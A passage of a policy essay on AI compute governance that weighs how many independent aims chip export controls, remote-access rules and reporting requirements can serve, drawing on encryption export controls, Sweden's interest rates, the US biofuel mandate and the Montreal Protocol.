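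This argument needs a reasonable estimate of the standard deviation. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, points out that Brainard's analysis covers what the economist Frank Knight called risks, which a policymaker can express as probabilities. The analysis takes the structure of the model as given, but policymakers may not know which variables belong in it. For AI, this is the more serious problem. Central banks have decades of data on interest rates, but nobody has seen many cycles of chip controls, and reasonable people disagree about whether some of these controls strengthen or weaken the country that imposes them. If a tool's average effect were zero, Brainard's reasoning would imply not using it, however far the target was from its desired value.

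When several tools serve one target, it also matters more who sets them. Suppose BIS controls licensing (x), another agency controls remote rental (z), and military lead is 2x + 2z. Both agencies want a lead of 8. If each sees the other doing nothing, each chooses a setting of 4, and the lead is 16. If both then correct for this, both go back to zero. The agencies agree on the aim, but many combinations would achieve it and they have no way to settle on one. Acocella and colleagues call this a coordination failure. A central planner with more instruments than targets can fix the surplus instruments at any convenient value and solve for the rest, but independent players can't. Acocella and colleagues also mention an international version, in which every country tries to set its own balance of payments, although the balances must add up to zero. One country can solve the problem by giving up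 its instrument. An agency could do the same by announcing a setting and keeping it fixed.

### When people respond to the policy

Brainard's case for caution treats people's behaviour as fixed. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2023) show that a central bank's caution can be counterproductive when people expect it. When inflation rises, a bank that is unsure how strongly its policy works raises interest rates by less than it otherwise would. But if businesses and workers foresee this, they expect more inflation, and prices rise further. The bank can end up making the large rate increase it wanted to avoid, and still miss its inflation target. The Banque de France, in a plain-language account of this work, concludes that the case for caution weakens as expectations respond more to policy, and that caution becomes counterproductive in the extreme case. Chip controls might have a similar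 problem. Smugglers who expect weak enforcement while officials find out what works have a reason to invest in their routes, and officials may then need tougher enforcement than they would have needed at the start.

This is a case of Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism that people adjust to the policy they expect. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas aimed it at the framework he called "the theory of economic policy" and credited to Tinbergen. He concluded that simulations with the major models of the time, which economists had fitted to past data, could in principle offer "no useful information as to the actual consequences of alternative economic policies".

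His easiest example is consumer spending. In Milton Friedman's theory, people spend according to the income they expect to last. Suppose they spend 90 cents of each dollar of lasting income, and that 80% of past variation in incomes was lasting. An economist will find from past data that people spend 72 cents of an extra dollar on average. That figure is correct for the past, but if the government relies on it and starts sending households one-off payments, people will learn that these payments don't last and will spend much less than 72 cents of each dollar.

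More data would not solve this. Lucas said explicitly that his concern was the difference between the true relationships before and after a policy change, not errors in estimating the old one. Good forecasts don't answer his objection either, since a model can predict next quarter well while its parameters slowly drift. In AI policy, buyers' response to a licence refusal they expect to be temporary is a poor guide to their response to a permanent ban. They might wait out a temporary refusal or use the chips they already have, but a permanent ban gives them a reason to pay for an alternative.

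Acocella and colleagues argue that if people look ahead, a patient policymaker who makes credible announcements can sometimes reach its targets with fewer instruments than targets, because announcements of future settings act as additional instruments. For example, a government that credibly announces a testing requirement two years ahead may get developers to hire evaluators now. The argument requires the policymaker and the public to have the same information about how the system works, which is a strong assumption when developers know far more about their models than regulators do.

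It also matters whether the people affected by a policy only adapt to it or have a conflicting target of their own. Suppose military lead is L = 2x − y, where x is the strictness of a government's licensing and y is its rival's spending on chip factories. The government wants a lead of 8 and the rival wants 0. Each has one instrument and one target, so each could succeed if the other's instrument stayed fixed. Starting from y = 0, the government sets x = 4 and the rival responds with y = 8. The government then raises x to 8 and the rival raises y to 16, then x goes to 12 and y to 24, and so on without end. Acocella and colleagues describe this kind of game, which has no equilibrium, and suggest that economic warfare may follow unless a player gives up the use of an instrument.

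Real arms races don't escalate forever, because using the instruments costs money. Suppose each player's loss is the squared miss plus the square of its own setting. The game then has an equilibrium at x = y ≈ 5.3, with a lead of about 5.3. If the rival didn't respond, the government would choose x = 3.2 and have a lead of 6.4. The rival's response leaves it with stricter controls and a smaller lead. Acocella and colleagues accept that such costs change the results, because a player who also cares about its instrument has more targets than instruments and never fully controls the outcome. They advise including these costs only when they are real. They are real in chip policy, since licensing reduces exporters' sales and factories cost billions.

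An instrument may have a large effect on military lead when a rival first encounters it but a small one after the rival has responded. A government that cares about the long run should use the later effect when it applies Mundell's principle to pair instruments with targets. Lucas's problem also applies to instruments that aren't aimed at a rival, such as a testing requirement for domestic developers, because developers will adapt to the test, but their aim isn't the exact opposite of the government's.

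### Estimating the effects

To apply this to AI, a government needs the table A, which lists each tool's effect on each target. No such table seems to have been published. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) comes closest in form, with a rubric that scores a policy from 0 to 100 on each of five objectives. The researchers interviewed 24 experts and wrote 31 detailed criteria, such as testing requirements and whistleblower protections. They then split policy documents into 200-word passages and used a language model to measure how close in meaning the best-matching passage was to each criterion. They developed the method on 91 policies chosen as good examples and checked it on 883 more documents.

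The US defence authorisation act scored about 60 on national security and 53 on safety and security, while the EU's AI Act scored about 53 and 61. The 20 policies chosen as models of safety and security averaged 53.3 on that objective but 54.7 on national security. The researchers attribute this overlap largely to shared language about cybersecurity. Their main finding is that AI policies address several objectives at once.

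Putting these scores into A would be a mistake. They measure what a text is about, and the researchers warn that the method doesn't distinguish between promoting, restricting and exempting something. A rule that bans chip exports could therefore get the same score as one that permits them, although their effects have opposite signs. Most scores also fall between 40 and 65, partly because of how the language model represents meaning. Anyone who read them as effects would conclude, without good reason, that most AI policies are nearly identical. Several of the experts also pointed out that a policy's impact depends on its funding and enforcement as well as its text.

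The rubric is more useful at an earlier stage. High scores on several objectives show which entries in A to estimate, and may indicate that legislators expect one instrument to serve several targets. The interviews also revealed two of the difficulties that Tinbergen's approach would predict. One expert objected that the list mixes instruments with targets, because industrial policy is a tool and the other four objectives are goals. The experts also found the numerical weights within each objective too abstract to criticise, which suggests that officials might struggle to state the weights in a loss function.

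Researchers could estimate actual effects with the ordinary methods of policy evaluation. They could compare chips just above a legal performance limit with chips just below it, or developers covered by California's and New York's laws with smaller ones that are not. They could also compare outcomes before and after a rule that took effect at different times in different places. Each comparison should measure effects on all the targets, because a study of only whether export licences slow a rival's army would not show what the licences cost the domestic chip industry. For rules that don't exist yet, the government could ask experts to estimate a range for each effect. These ranges would also provide the estimates of uncertainty that Brainard's method needs, though experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

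Rough estimates may be enough to decide which instrument should serve which target. Suppose experts put licensing's effect on military lead between 1.5 and 2.5 and its effect on income between −2.5 and −1.5, and the subsidy's effect on lead between 0.2 and 0.8 and its effect on income between 1.5 and 2.5. The subsidy that hits both targets could then be anywhere from about 0.9 to 6.2, which is too wide to budget for. But licensing has the larger relative effect on military lead throughout these ranges. The government could therefore assign licensing to lead and the subsidy to income now, start with moderate settings, and let each agency adjust as results come in.

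## Earlier regulatory tools that were given several aims

Nobody has measured how each AI policy tool affects each aim, but governments have decades of experience with other tools that had to serve several aims. American officials used export rules on encryption to protect intelligence-gathering, while industry wanted to sell secure products. Sweden's central bank raised interest rates partly because it worried about household debt. Congress wrote the American biofuel mandate to help farmers, reduce oil imports and cut emissions. In each of these cases, the aims eventually required different settings of the same tool. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, served two aims well for many years with one set of limits.

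### Export controls on encryption

American export controls had mixed aims from the start. Congress passed the Export Control Act of 1949, which historians often treat as a Cold War measure, partly to manage shortages, according to a review in Phenomenal World of a book by Mario Daniels and John Krige. President Truman used export limits to keep goods such as steel at home and hold down prices. The bill nearly failed over cottonseed oil, which southern congressmen wanted to sell abroad because a surplus had depressed its price.

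In the same year, the United States and its allies founded CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It is the closest precedent for today's controls on AI chips. Its members agreed on lists of banned technologies but not on how much trade to give up for them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) recounts that the allies tended to put trade ahead of security, while Washington wanted longer lists and stricter enforcement. Members could request exceptions for items with little military significance. By the 1970s, exceptions ran into the thousands each year, and Washington itself was requesting more and more of them. American presidents also began to use the controls to punish Soviet conduct, such as the trial of a dissident, a purpose the allies had never agreed to. When Washington extended its sanctions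 to European firms after Poland declared martial law in 1981, European governments told the firms to ignore them. Toshiba at first refused to sell the Soviet Union milling machines that would make Soviet submarines quieter, but sold them illegally after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. CoCom probably still slowed the Soviet military, but the Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s.

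Encryption caused a similar conflict within the United States. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. American law did not limit encryption at home but treated most of it as a munition when companies wanted to sell it abroad. *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a National Research Council study that Congress requested, identified two purposes of this policy. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which makes foreign communications harder to intercept. The other was to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed.

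The main setting was the length of the key. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed with the Commerce Department and a software company to speed up export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, doubt that this satisfied either side. A personal computer could crack a 40-bit message in about a month, so 40-bit encryption could not protect a company's product plans. Yet even weak encryption would have hampered the NSA if enough people had used it, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording, which is too little time to decrypt it. The compromise therefore served both aims badly. Diffie and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in freer exports,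 but the council's panel, which included many former officials, also recommended looser controls.

The policy also weakened security inside the United States. American computer companies made about half their sales abroad, and most did not want to develop, market and support two versions of a product. In one example from the National Research Council, Americans could buy a boxed version of Netscape's web browser with strong encryption, but far more of them used the version on the internet, which had weak encryption because foreigners could download it too. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, though the council expected that many would not. The effect on Americans was partly intentional. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2001 report *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration used export controls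 to influence which products Americans could buy, because it was not trying to change the law on domestic use directly.

The problem was harder because the police had a further aim. They could accept strong encryption if they could obtain a key with a court order. No key length meets that requirement, because a longer key makes a message harder to read for everyone who doesn't have it. The government therefore tried a second instrument, and in 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which used 80-bit keys and left copies with two federal agencies. Few people outside government wanted it. From the end of 1996 companies could export products of any strength if a third party held a spare key. They could also export 56-bit products without a spare key if they promised to develop a spare-key system within two years, and officials renewed these licences every six months to check on progress. The government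 had thus made its second instrument a condition for export under the first, and companies that wanted to export had to build something that many of their customers distrusted. Diffie and Landau add that the intelligence agencies lost enthusiasm as the proposals came to suit the police, because court orders for individual suspects are no use for searching foreign communications in bulk.

Meanwhile, the permitted key lengths were becoming obsolete. The Congressional Research Service notes that a 40-bit key was broken in 3.5 hours in January 1997. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities, so the same equipment would have needed up to 26 years. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. Two months later the government announced that companies could export 56-bit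 products to most countries without provision for spare keys, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys.

In January 2000 the government largely stopped using key length as its criterion. Under the new rules, the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) reviewed each product once before sale and received reports afterwards, according to its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). It could still refuse licences for sensitive sales to foreign governments and armed forces. A product's treatment now depended on who was buying it and whether it was meant for individual users or national networks. Diffie and Landau call this a clever compromise, because the NSA's main target is national communication systems, not small companies. In fiscal year 2000, licence applications fell by 37% to 1,094, and the agency denied nine of them. The police already had a separate tool in the Communications Assistance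 for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, which requires telephone companies to make their networks tappable but to decrypt a call only if they supplied the encryption.

The controls had some success. Diffie and Landau, who opposed them, write that the controls prevented the widespread use of cryptography for forty of their fifty years, and the officials behind them had wanted only a delay. The cost is harder to establish. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, predicted in 1998 that the policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002, but the government abandoned the policy before anyone could check. Critics also cited a 1999 count of more than 800 foreign encryption products, at least 167 of them strong, but such counts probably overstated what foreigners could get elsewhere. When the National Research Council's panel read the brochures and manuals of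 some foreign products, it found serious weaknesses. One British product accepted keys of a single character.

Some of the damage appeared only fifteen years later. To get quick approval, exporters had to limit both the keys that encrypted messages and the larger keys used to set up a connection, which could have no more than 512 bits. The designers of the protocol that secures web traffic therefore included deliberately weak "export-grade" options, which many servers still accepted in 2015. That year, researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that let someone intercepting a connection trick a modern browser into using a weak key. More than a quarter of secure web servers supported the option that FREAK exploited. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that Logjam threatened 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular. After a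 week of preparation, they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Both attacks depended on the weak options created for the export rules, though FREAK also required a programming error and Logjam a flaw in the protocol. Adrian and colleagues note that only the NSA was supposed to be able to break these options.

### Interest rates and household debt in Sweden

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, aims for inflation of 2%. Between July 2010 and July 2011 it raised its policy rate in seven steps from 0.25% to 2%. The economy was recovering quickly from the financial crisis, and most of the bank's board also worried about household debt, which had reached about 170% of disposable income. Limiting that debt seemed to require a higher rate than meeting the inflation target did.

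Headline inflation rose to 3% in 2011, mainly because the Swedish price index counts mortgage interest, which the bank had just increased. Without that effect, inflation was 1.4% in 2011, 1.0% in 2012, 0.9% in 2013 and 0.5% in 2014, while unemployment stayed near 8%. The bank began cutting its rate in December 2011. The rate fell below zero in February 2015 and reached −0.5% a year later.

Lars Svensson, who had urged central banks to publish the weights in their loss functions, was a deputy governor of the Riksbank at the time. He repeatedly voted for lower rates and left the bank in 2013. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Leaning Against the Wind* (2017), he used the Riksbank's own estimates to argue that raising interest rates by one percentage point for a year increases unemployment by about half a point but reduces the real value of household debt by only about 1% after five years. A reduction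 that small does little to prevent a crisis, and if one comes anyway, it hits an economy that is already weaker.

Svensson also argued that the policy could increase the burden of debt. Mortgages are fixed in kronor, and borrowers had expected prices and wages to rise in line with the target. If inflation is 1% instead of 2% for four years, a mortgage is worth about 4% more in real terms than the borrower expected. On this view, the bank had misjudged both the direction and the size of the effect, and no weighting of inflation against debt would have justified the rate increases.

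The bank's defenders denied that debt had been the main reason. Per Jansson, another deputy governor, argued in 2014 that the strong recovery had justified the increases, and that inflation fell short because growth and interest rates abroad were lower than almost anyone had forecast. In their 2016 review for the Swedish parliament, Marvin Goodfriend and Mervyn King were also fairly sympathetic to the early increases, given what the bank knew at the time. The majority had also argued that a debt crisis would do far more harm to jobs and inflation than a somewhat higher rate. Svensson's calculation depends on how likely such a crisis was and how much the rate could change that likelihood, and one country's experience over a few years cannot settle either question.

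It is also hard to tell how much debt mattered to the decision, because the board set one number for several reasons and never stated the weight on each. A board member could therefore defend the same increase by citing debt when inflation was low and growth when critics said that debt was someone else's responsibility.

Debt was partly the responsibility of the financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen. In October 2010, three months after the first increase, it capped new mortgages at 85% of a home's value. In 2013 the government gave it the main responsibility for preventing dangerous borrowing. From June 2016 it required new borrowers whose mortgage exceeded 70% of the home's value to repay 2% of the loan each year, and those between 50% and 70% to repay 1%. The supervisor estimated in 2017 that this requirement reduced borrowing by affected households by about 9%. That figure covers only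 new borrowers, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1% effect of interest rates on all household debt. But a repayment rule has little influence on the price of food or the exchange rate, whereas the policy rate affects the whole economy. Mundell's principle would therefore assign lending rules to debt and the interest rate to inflation.

Debt kept growing despite the rules, reaching about 200% of disposable income by 2021 after years of interest rates near or below zero. The supervisor might have needed much stricter rules to offset such low rates, and these would have kept more young people from buying a home. Even so, the government could now choose how strict to be with borrowers without raising the interest rate for everyone.

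### The American biofuel mandate

Congress created the Renewable Fuel Standard in 2005 and greatly expanded it in the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007. The standard requires refiners and fuel importers to ensure that the country's fuel supply contains a certain volume of biofuel. The 2007 law set a target of 36 billion gallons for 2022. Most of the biofuel has been corn ethanol.

The law had three main aims. Improving energy security meant producing as much domestic fuel as possible, from any crop, for as long as the country depended on imported oil. Supporting farm income meant making fuel from the crops that American farmers already grew. For the climate, the right volume depended on how much carbon each fuel saved, after subtracting the carbon released when farmers plough up grassland to plant more corn.

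Congress saw the difference and divided the mandate into categories. Corn ethanol could fill at most 15 billion gallons of the 2022 total, and fuel from newly built plants had to cause at least 20% less greenhouse-gas emissions than petrol. Another 16 billion gallons had to be cellulosic fuel, made from material such as grass, wood and crop waste, with emissions at least 60% lower than petrol's. In principle, this gave the government separate instruments for farmers and the climate. But existing ethanol plants were exempt from the 20% rule, and the cellulosic industry hardly grew. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to lower the cellulosic requirement for 2022 to 0.63 billion gallons, 4% of the amount Congress had set, while the implied requirement for corn ethanol stayed at 15 billion.

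Lark and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, compared actual prices and land use between 2008 and 2016 with a model of what would have happened without the expanded mandate. They estimated that the expansion raised corn prices by 30% and other crop prices by 20%. Farmers planted 2.8 million more hectares of corn, an increase of 8.7%, and total cropland grew by 2.1 million hectares. Fertiliser use rose by 3–8% nationwide. After counting the carbon released from converted land, they concluded that corn ethanol was no better for the climate than petrol and probably at least 24% worse.

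Farzad Taheripour of Purdue University and colleagues, some of them at Argonne National Laboratory, disputed this. They replied that the study attributed too much land conversion to the mandate and overestimated how much carbon the converted land had lost. Lark and colleagues defended their results. An Argonne study had put emissions from corn ethanol 44–52% below those from petrol in 2019. The two camps differ mainly on land, because nobody can observe which fields farmers would have ploughed without the mandate. Fifteen years after Congress enlarged the programme, it is uncertain whether it has helped or harmed the climate. It clearly raised farm income, though livestock farmers had to pay more for feed.

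The energy security argument for the corn ethanol mandate became much weaker. Net imports supplied about 60% of American petroleum consumption in 2005, but by 2020 the country was a net exporter, mainly because of shale oil. The mandate did not shrink in response. In 2012, after a severe drought damaged the corn crop, several state governors asked the EPA to waive the mandate. The EPA refused because it did not find that the mandate itself was causing severe economic harm.

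Congress later added an instrument aimed at emissions, a tax credit in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 that pays producers more for fuel with lower emissions. In 2025, however, Congress ordered officials to leave emissions from indirect land-use change out of the calculation from 2026. These emissions occur when demand for biofuel raises crop prices and people convert more land to farming, so the credit no longer accounts for much of the effect that the researchers were arguing about.

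### How joint aims hold a coalition together

The best practical argument for tools with several aims is that they can be easier to pass into law. The biofuel mandate looks badly designed as climate policy, but the 2007 act that contained it passed the Senate by 86 votes to 8 and the House by 314 to 100. A bill to cap greenhouse-gas emissions would have limited them more directly, but it passed the House in 2009 by only 219 votes to 212, and the Senate never voted on it. Tinbergen's equations leave out this advantage because he assumed that the government can set any instrument it likes.

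Suppose a legislature has 100 members. Twenty want higher farm incomes, twenty want fewer oil imports, twenty want lower emissions, and forty oppose any new programme. A bill gets 20 votes if it serves one aim, 40 if it serves two, and 60 if it serves all three. If the joint tool achieves half of what three separate tools would, and the separate tools have a 30% chance of passing, the joint tool is the better choice.

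The three groups could instead trade votes and pass a package of separate tools. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed such bargains in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). But the package may not last, because once farmers have their payments, their representatives can join the forty opponents and repeal the carbon tax. Repealing a single mandate would also end the farmers' own benefit. Groups that don't trust each other can therefore make a lasting bargain by combining their aims in one tool.

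The coalition that protects the tool from its opponents also makes it hard for its supporters to correct. When new evidence suggests that corn ethanol does little for the climate, members who care about emissions would want to lower the required volume of corn ethanol. But the farm group would then leave the coalition, and the rest of the programme might collapse. Even the 2009 emissions bill needed farm-state votes, and its sponsors won some of them by agreeing that, for five years, the EPA would not count land conversion abroad against biofuels.

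The argument also assumes that the tool moves every target in the right direction, at least slightly. If Lark and colleagues are right, the mandate raised emissions. Legislators who voted for it because they wanted to reduce emissions would then have done better with no bill, unless the coalition later gave them something else in return.

Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues (2015), in *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy*, argue that governments often begin by subsidising clean industries, and that the firms which benefit later support a price on carbon. A popular tool can thus build political support for a more direct one. The biofuel programme shows that firms may instead use their influence to weaken the later tool, as when Congress changed the tax credit in 2025. Which outcome occurs may depend on whether the firms would profit from stricter rules. A wind turbine manufacturer gains from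 a carbon price, while an ethanol producer gains only if the emissions calculation favours ethanol.

A government that needs a coalition can reasonably combine the aims in one law but give each its own setting, as Congress tried to do with cellulosic fuel. It can also specify in advance what evidence would change each setting. Otherwise, officials will have to renegotiate the whole law to change any part of it.

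### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Later amendments banned CFCs and extended the treaty to other gases. Every country in the United Nations has ratified the treaty, and production and use of the gases have fallen by about 99% from their peak.

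CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of CFC-12, once the usual refrigerant in cars, warms the climate about 10,900 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. One instrument served two targets, protecting the ozone layer and slowing climate change, because both required cutting CFCs to zero. *The Importance of the Montreal Protocol in Protecting Climate* (Velders et al., 2007) estimates that by 2010 the reductions would be equivalent to roughly 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. This was about five times the annual target of the Kyoto Protocol, which governments had written to address climate change.

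They began to diverge because of the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not harm the ozone layer. The most common of these, HFC-134a, warms the climate about 1,430 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Replacing a kilogram of CFC-12 with a kilogram of HFC-134a still reduces the warming by 87%. But people in hot countries were buying air conditioners by the million. Velders and colleagues projected in 2009 that, if governments limited neither HFCs nor carbon dioxide, HFC emissions in 2050 could have 9–19% of the warming effect of all carbon dioxide emissions.

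Tightening the existing limits could not solve this. Once a country has stopped using CFCs, its limit on them cannot be made stricter, and a faster phase-out of the remaining ozone-depleting gases would push more users towards HFCs. The Kyoto Protocol covered HFCs, but only as part of a total for several gases, and it set no limits for developing countries, where demand was growing fastest.

Micronesia and Mauritius proposed in 2009 that the Montreal Protocol should also control HFCs. India, China and some other countries objected that an ozone treaty should not regulate gases that do not harm ozone. The parties agreed in 2016 on the Kigali Amendment, which requires rich countries to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036 and developing countries to cut them by 80–85% by the mid-2040s. The treaty's scientific advisers estimated in their 2022 assessment that these cuts would avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by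 2100.

The Kigali Amendment added a second policy instrument to the Montreal Protocol without creating a new institution. Governments kept the treaty's reporting system, its trade rules and the fund that pays developing countries to convert their factories, and added a separate schedule for HFCs. They also kept the support of the treaty's coalition. American chemical companies had developed substitutes for HFCs and wanted a market for them, and the US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. A second instrument can be as politically strong as a joint one if somebody stands to profit from it.

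### Signs of an overloaded tool

The clearest sign that a tool has too many aims is that informed people disagree about which direction to adjust it. In Sweden, they disagreed about whether to raise or lower the interest rate. American companies wanted longer encryption keys while the NSA wanted short ones, and people who accept the findings of Lark and colleagues want less corn ethanol while farm groups want more. When a tool has one aim, people usually argue about how far or how fast to go, as governments did over CFCs. Better evidence may narrow a disagreement about direction, but it won't end it if the two sides care about different targets.

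Another sign of an overloaded tool is that exceptions to it tend to multiply. CoCom granted thousands a year, and American officials let banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies have stronger encryption than other customers abroad. Officials used these case-by-case decisions to do what the general rule could not. Exceptions alone are weak evidence, because almost every rule causes hardship for someone. The Montreal Protocol also allowed them, for example for asthma inhalers, but they dwindled as substitutes arrived.

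The official reason for a tool may also change while its setting stays the same. Truman's export controls began largely as a way to manage shortages and were later used to wage the Cold War. Dependence on foreign oil helped justify the biofuel mandate, which remained after that dependence ended. When a tool has several aims, its supporters can defend it by citing whichever aim currently looks best, so no single failure counts against it. An agency can guard against this by writing down, when it adopts a tool, what each aim requires and what result would count as failure.

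A policy may also fall short on a target that no one in charge is monitoring. Officials deciding on export licences had to consider whether the NSA could read foreign messages, but nobody was responsible for the security of an American who downloaded the weaker browser. In Sweden, the statistics office published figures on the neglected target every month. This is partly why the policy there changed within two years, while the encryption rules lasted for most of a decade.

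A more direct test is to ask whether officials would use the tool differently if someone else took care of one of its aims. If the Riksbank would have set a lower interest rate had good lending rules been in place, then concern about debt was keeping the rate higher than its inflation aim required. If officials would change nothing, the tool is not overloaded, however many aims its preamble lists. For example, before HFCs became a concern, negotiators would have banned CFCs even if they had been told to ignore the climate.

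These signs come from cases that are well known because something went wrong or, in Montreal's case, unusually well. They can show how overloading does damage, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because tools that serve two aims without trouble get less attention. The American phase-out of leaded petrol, for example, protected both children's brains and the catalytic converters that clean exhaust fumes. Discussions of policy with several aims seldom mention it, because both aims required removing all the lead and so did not conflict.

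The choice of cases is biased in the other direction too. Separate instruments that never pass, such as the 2009 emissions bill, leave no results to criticise, which makes joint tools look worse by comparison. Joint tools also get no credit for disasters they may have prevented, such as a Swedish housing crash that higher interest rates might have averted, while Sweden's inflation shortfall is recorded in the statistics.

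Researchers could reduce these biases by drawing a random sample of laws and failed bills. Before looking at the results, they would record each one's aims and the setting each aim required. They could then compare tools that had compatible aims to tools that had conflicting ones, and check how often legislators added a second instrument and how long that took. In the cases here, six years passed between the first Swedish rate increase and the repayment rule, nearly eight between the 40-bit agreement and the rules of January 2000, and seven between the first proposal on HFCs and the Kigali Amendment.

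## The separate levers inside compute controls

A government that uses chip licences for too many aims may not have to invent another instrument, because compute controls already include several. Officials can block a chip's sale abroad, limit who rents it, require developers to report what they train on it, check where it is, give researchers time on it, or charge for its use. Whether compute controls can serve four aims depends on how many of these levers are independent.

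### Restricting a rival's supply

BIS controls chip exports by setting a performance limit above which a chip needs a licence and deciding which applications to approve. This changes what exporters sell and what Chinese companies can buy. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case. The Federal Register rule requires exporters to certify that making the chips for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better products for American users. It also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test each product's performance. Exporters must also list any remote users based in China, Russia and six other places, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Officials therefore learn much more about the sale than about what happens to a chip after delivery.

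The obvious way to evade a licence is to buy through a company in another country. Since November 2023 the requirement has depended on where the buyer has its headquarters, so it also covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But an intermediary can hide who owns it or resell the chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and some of those chips may have gone to China. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unusually high. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

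Congress may soon take part of this lever away from BIS. The AI Overwatch Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills on 3 December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval leaders needed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package.

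Controls on chipmaking equipment work one step earlier and are meant to limit what Chinese factories can make. Officials choose which machines, parts and repair services the toolmakers, mostly American, Dutch and Japanese, may supply to which factories. Few companies sell the machines, which are large and need regular servicing, so officials can track them more easily than chips. Chinese factories have responded by buying machines before new rules took effect and by using older machines to print each layer of a chip in several passes, which is slower and wastes more chips.

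BIS extended the equipment and chip controls together in October 2023, with the stated aim of restricting China's ability to buy or make advanced chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The firm's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes a later rule that controlled some advanced tools worldwide but exempted countries with equivalent controls. The tool controls work only if those countries cooperate. The Match Act would press them to adopt the American restrictions. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) mentions it alongside the AI Overwatch Act in covering the defence bill.

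Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could often rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence, and one that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

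"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A customer could still try to evade the rule by renting from several unconnected data centres to stay below the threshold, setting up a front company, or claiming that a language model is a recommender system. Officials rely on data-centre operators to notice such evasion, and the rule requires operators to investigate who owns their customers.

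### Learning who uses compute

Customer checks by cloud providers can target criminals as well as restrict China's access to compute. A provider can verify a customer's identity, owners and means of payment, and can see how many chips the customer uses and for how long, usually without reading the customer's data. It can then refuse service or alert the authorities. A criminal might use a false identity or divide the work among providers so that none sees all of it.

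In the United States, the two 2026 rules require these checks only for certain chips and customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify all their foreign customers, but it did not finish the rule before President Biden left office. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* by the news agency IANS (2026). Voluntary reporting protects providers that want to help, but does little about those that would rather not know whether their services are being misused.

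Reporting rules require developers to tell officials about large training runs. Officials set the compute threshold for reporting and decide what a report must contain. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring reports from both developers and cloud providers, which would let officials compare the two. A developer could avoid reporting by training abroad, dividing a run into stages, or finding a more efficient method that keeps the run below the threshold. In 2023, Biden ordered developers to report the largest runs, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model crosses the Act's threshold.

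### Functions built into chips

The Chip Security Act, another of the bills that congressional leaders want in the defence package, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. Inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves would meet this requirement, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

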